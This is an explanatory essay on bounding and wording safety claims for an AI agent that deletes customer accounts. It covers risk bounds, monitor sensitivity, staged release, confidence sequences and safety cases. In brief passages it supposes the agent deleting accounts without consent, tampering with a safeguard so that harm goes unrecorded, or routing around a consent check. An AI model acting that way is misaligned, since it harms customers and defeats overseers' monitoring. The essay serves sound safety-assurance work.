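A developer who can't model the environment exactly could instead estimate the risk of each action just before the agent takes it. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose bounds for this purpose. Their system considers many theories of how the world works and uses data to update the probability of each. It then looks for a theory that is both plausible and pessimistic about the action, by maximizing

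P(theory | data) × P(harm | action, theory, data)

With enough independent data from an unchanging source, the probability of harm under the selected theory is at least as high as under the true one. The enforcement layer can block the action if the probability under the selected theory exceeds a threshold.

Suppose the accounts agent is about to delete an account, and the system considers three theories about the consent database.

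| Theory | Probability of the theory | Probability of an unauthorized deletion | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records are up to date | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Withdrawals sometimes arrive late | 9% | 2% | 0.18% |
| An error has mixed up customers' records | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

The products sum to an average risk of 0.77%. The third theory has the largest product, so the cautious estimate is 50% and the system blocks the deletion. The average alone would not have shown that one plausible theory predicts a serious problem.

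Unlike a conventional shield, this method doesn't require the developer to know the true model in advance, but that model must be among the theories considered and have a starting probability above zero. The basic result doesn't establish how much data is enough. Bengio and colleagues derive a separate bound for data that aren't independent, and stress that their bounds hold only with some probability. They leave open how to calculate the probabilities accurately and how to represent harm in a practical system. They also warn that an agent might tamper with the safeguard by reaching states in which the system fails to record harm.

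Even if the risk limit on each action is accurate, violations can accumulate. If the system permits deletions with a risk of up to 1 in 10,000, the agent could make 20 unauthorized deletions in its 200,000 decisions a year. To keep the expected number at or below one a year, the developer would have to lower the threshold to 1 in 200,000. The system would then also block any legitimate deletion whose cautious risk estimate was above that threshold.

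## How to word the claim and keep it valid after release

Before publishing a claim about the accounts agent, the developer has to combine the corrections for coverage, detection and deployment. If the agent made n deletion decisions without a recorded violation, and the monitor records a share s of violations, the 95% upper bound on the violation rate per decision is

(1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / s

With 40 decisions and a sensitivity of 80%, the bound is 9%. The company expects 200,000 such decisions a year, so the agent could commit up to 18,000 violations, 60 times the 300 that the uncorrected test result suggested.

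Even 18,000 is optimistic, because the developer estimated the 80% from only 50 planted violations. Allowing for the uncertainty in that estimate raises the bound to 13%, or about 27,000 a year. Both figures hold only if decisions in deployment resemble the 40 in the test, which included no merges.

Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 decisions, or 20 violations a year, takes about 37,000 clean decisions at 80% sensitivity. Testing them would cost only $3,700 at 10 cents each, but the developer would need as many varied, realistic conversations as the company's customers produce in ten weeks.

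If the database enforces a consent check, evidence about the check can replace most of that testing. Engineers can test the check without the agent by calling every route to a deletion when consent is missing, already withdrawn, or withdrawn at the same instant as the call. Tests of the agent are still useful for measuring how often it attempts forbidden deletions and how many legitimate ones it completes.

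### Three versions of the public statement

Testing does not support the sentence "Our agent never deletes an account without consent," because the agent had only 40 chances to break the rule. A reviewer should ask for that number and whether "never" describes a count, a rate or an impossibility.

A bounded statement would read: "In testing, version 1.4 of our agent faced 40 deletion decisions where it lacked valid consent, and our monitor, which catches about 80% of violations, recorded none. With 95% confidence, the agent deletes without consent in at most 9% of such decisions, or up to 18,000 times a year at our expected volume." Few companies would publish that statement, so a developer has good reason to run the other 37,000 tests first. A reviewer should ask how the developer chose the conversations, whether many came from the same template, and who planted the violations used to measure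 the monitor. The reviewer should also ask how many earlier versions failed and whether the developer fixed the length of the test in advance.

With the check in place, the developer can write: "Our agent cannot delete an account, or erase one through a merge, unless our database holds the customer's valid consent at that moment. This is true as long as every deletion passes through the database's consent check and only customers can change their consent records." The reviewer should ask who compiled the list of routes to a deletion, which employees can change the permissions, and what happens when the consent database is unavailable. The reviewer should also ask to attempt a forbidden deletion in person. The statement doesn't cover the agent's other rules, so the company shouldn't shorten it to "our agent can't break our policies".

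### Releasing the agent in stages

The check could contain a mistake, so the developer may prefer to start with a few customers and expand only as long as nothing goes wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, calculate how fast such an expansion can go, with self-driving vehicles as their main example.

The calculation starts with P, the assessor's confidence before release that the system's failure rate is exactly zero. Nobody could defend a high P for a language model alone, since training leaves every available action with some probability. For an agent behind a small, verified consent check, a high P is plausible. If the system isn't perfect, its failure rate could be anything, so the method assumes the least favorable rate. After T clean decisions, the confidence that the next kT decisions will also be clean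 is at least the lowest value, for any x between 0 and 1, of

[P + (1 − P)x^(1+k)] / [P + (1 − P)x]

Here x is the chance that a flawed system would have made the first T decisions without a violation. The table gives the P that Bishop and colleagues require for 95% confidence in the next stage. The last column applies this to the accounts agent, starting from 40 clean decisions and ending at 200,000.

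| Confidence before release that the rate is zero | Size of next stage, relative to all clean operation so far | Stages needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2 times | 47 |
| 82% | 1 times | 13 |
| 88% | 2 times | 8 |
| 92% | 5 times | 5 |
| 95% | 100 times | 2 |

If the assessor is 92% confident that the failure rate is zero, the 40 decisions support another 200, about nine hours of the company's full traffic. If those contain no violations, the next three stages can have 1,200, 7,200 and 43,200 decisions, and the fifth covers the rest of the year. Each stage carries a 5% risk, but the chance of any violation across all five, judged before release, is at most 8% rather than 25%, because the assessor gives only an 8% chance to the system being able to fail at all. In the last row, the evidence from operation adds almost nothing to what the assessor already believed.

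The permitted stage is measured by the fleet's total operation, so a growing fleet finishes it sooner. In one example, five vehicles run for two years without a mishap, which at k = 5 supports ten more years for the same five vehicles. If the manufacturer then adds ten vehicles a month, the stage lasts ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year makes it last more than 15 months.

Ordinary self-driving cars are too complex for a zero failure rate to be plausible, so Bishop and colleagues treat a tiny rate as zero for a short initial period. For example, if an assessor is 80% confident that a car has at most one accident per 100 million kilometers, and one car drives for a month without an accident, the assessor can allow three cars the next month with at most a 10% chance of an accident. The approximation is good for about the first million kilometers.

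These numbers hold only if the system and the way people use it stay the same, and each decision carries the same risk, independently of the others. The early customers must also resemble the later ones, so a pilot with the company's most patient customers would provide little support for the claim. Someone must notice any violation, or a stage may appear free of violations when it wasn't. P also needs its own evidence. Bishop and colleagues recall that the Space Shuttle's early software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, despite expensive development and verification.

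In a staged release, developers also find flaws by letting them cause harm. David Robinson, a former safety transparency lead at OpenAI, makes a related criticism of the company in Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*. He argues that fixing problems only as they emerge guarantees failures, and that an irreversible loss of control over AI would be worse than any single nuclear meltdown. The accounts agent's developer can limit the harm by keeping deleted accounts recoverable during the rollout.

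### A bound for live monitoring

During a staged release, the developer will check the results every day and may publish a figure whenever the results look good. This makes an ordinary 95% bound unreliable, just as extending a test until the agent passes does. The developer therefore needs a confidence sequence, which stays valid no matter when they stop.

A simple one divides the 5% chance of error among the possible numbers of violations: half for zero, a quarter for one, an eighth for two, and so on. After n decisions with k recorded violations, the upper bound is the rate p at which the chance of seeing k or fewer violations is

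0.05 / 2^(k+1)

It works because the number of recorded violations never goes down. For any true rate p and count k, there is a number of decisions at which a count of k first becomes low enough to exclude p. If the count is k or lower at a later look, it was also k or lower at that point. The chance of wrongly excluding p at that point therefore covers all later looks for that k, and these chances add up to 5% over all k.

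| Violations recorded in 100,000 live decisions | Bound per 100,000, length fixed in advance | Bound per 100,000, valid at any time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 6.3 | 9.0 |
| 3 | 7.8 | 11.6 |

A bound that stays valid whenever the developer checks the results is only modestly looser than one that allows a single planned check. The developer still has to divide the bound by the monitor's sensitivity, and the bound assumes that one unchanged agent makes independent decisions.

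### What voids the claim

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, point out that a safety argument stays valid only while its predictions about the system and its surroundings hold, and that someone has to revisit it when they don't. The bounded and guaranteed claims about the accounts agent rest on different predictions, so a change can invalidate one claim without affecting the other.

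| Change | Bounded claim | Guaranteed claim |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Void until the developer tests the new version | Stands if the new model can't find a route around the check |
| New tool | Void for any decision the tool could affect | Void until engineers show that the tool can't bypass the check or alter consent |
| New user group | Void unless the test covered similar requests | Stands if the company records their consent in the same way |
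| New instructions | Void unless the developer can show they make no difference | Stands |
| New detector | Void until the developer measures its sensitivity | Stands, because the detector doesn't block deletions |

The developer can store the versions of all five with the claim and automatically withdraw it from the website when any of them changes. Otherwise, a routine update by another team may void the claim without anyone noticing.

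### After the first recorded violation

Suppose the monitor records the agent's first unauthorized deletion at live decision 50,000. The developer should restore the account, tell the customer and report the violation wherever it published the claim. If the claim was a guarantee, at least one of its assumptions was false, and the developer should withdraw the guarantee until engineers find out which.

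Assuming perfect detection, the violation also raises the bound that is valid at any time from 7.4 to 12.8 per 100,000 decisions, or from 15 to 26 violations a year. The staged-release calculation gives no new figure, because a single failure rules out a rate of zero. Bishop and colleagues consider this total loss of confidence reasonable early on. If a car is supposed to have less than one serious accident in 100 million kilometers, one in the first 100,000 kilometers is a strong warning.

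Engineers should next look for the class of violations that this one belongs to. If the customer had withdrawn consent three minutes before the deletion, they should search the logs for every deletion soon after a withdrawal, and test that situation with other delays and other tools. They should also check how the violation was discovered. If a customer complained and the monitor had recorded nothing, the estimate of the monitor's sensitivity is probably too high.

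Once the developer repairs the agent, it is a new version and its count begins at zero. The new version can't be credited with the old one's 49,999 clean decisions while the violation is left out. The company should publish both versions' records instead of advertising only "no violations since March". Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may not lower its failure rate, which could go up and down from one repair to the next.

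### Safety cases

A safety case organizes this evidence into a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The argument starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can directly support each one. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram that also shows the context and the reasoning behind each step.

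For the accounts agent, the main claim would be that it can't delete an account without consent. This would depend on three other claims: that every deletion passes through the check, that only customers can change consent records, and that the check matches the rule. The evidence for these would be the list of routes, the database permissions and the proof of the code. Bragg and Habli propose adding a safe state that the system can fall back to. Here, the software could switch off deletion and pass requests to employees.

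On September 28, 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* to require structured safety documentation before any reinforcement-learning run of its most advanced models continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as a long-term goal and acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜 describes the review process in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on a Chinese financial news site. A team member who didn't write the case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissent report, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. Training pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. A new problem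 that may invalidate the case triggers a plan to pause the affected runs. OpenAI would publish its findings after serious incidents.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that these guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before release to customers.

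Safety engineers object to the way AI developers use safety cases. Feakins and colleagues argue that most safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on the moment of deployment and essentially report that tests found nothing wrong. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in a test. A safety case that merely confirms a decision already made is "paper safety". They also discuss a criticism by the AI safety researcher Greenblatt, who thinks safety cases harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They think a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development. Their objection to relying on clean test results would apply to a safety case for the accounts agent that rested on its 100,000 clean episodes, but mostly not to one built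 on the consent check.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls OpenAI's guidelines a good list of aspirations but doubts that they would be enough for a sufficiently advanced AI. One worry is that they rely on listing risks, and a list can leave something out. Another is that they don't count an attempt as an incident if a safeguard stops it. By that rule, the accounts agent's violation count would stay at zero even if the check blocked a thousand deletions, though those attempts would show that only the check was protecting customers.

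A forum post, *openai has already ended an internal pause*, criticizes OpenAI's earlier safety framework because outsiders learn nothing from a review against an unpublished standard. Outside assessors can partly address this problem. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, including METR and Apollo Research, to complement its safety cases. Apollo will examine claims such as that models "have not attempted subversion during internal use", which is a claim of zero violations. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but can't request a removal simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how any removal limits what readers can judge.
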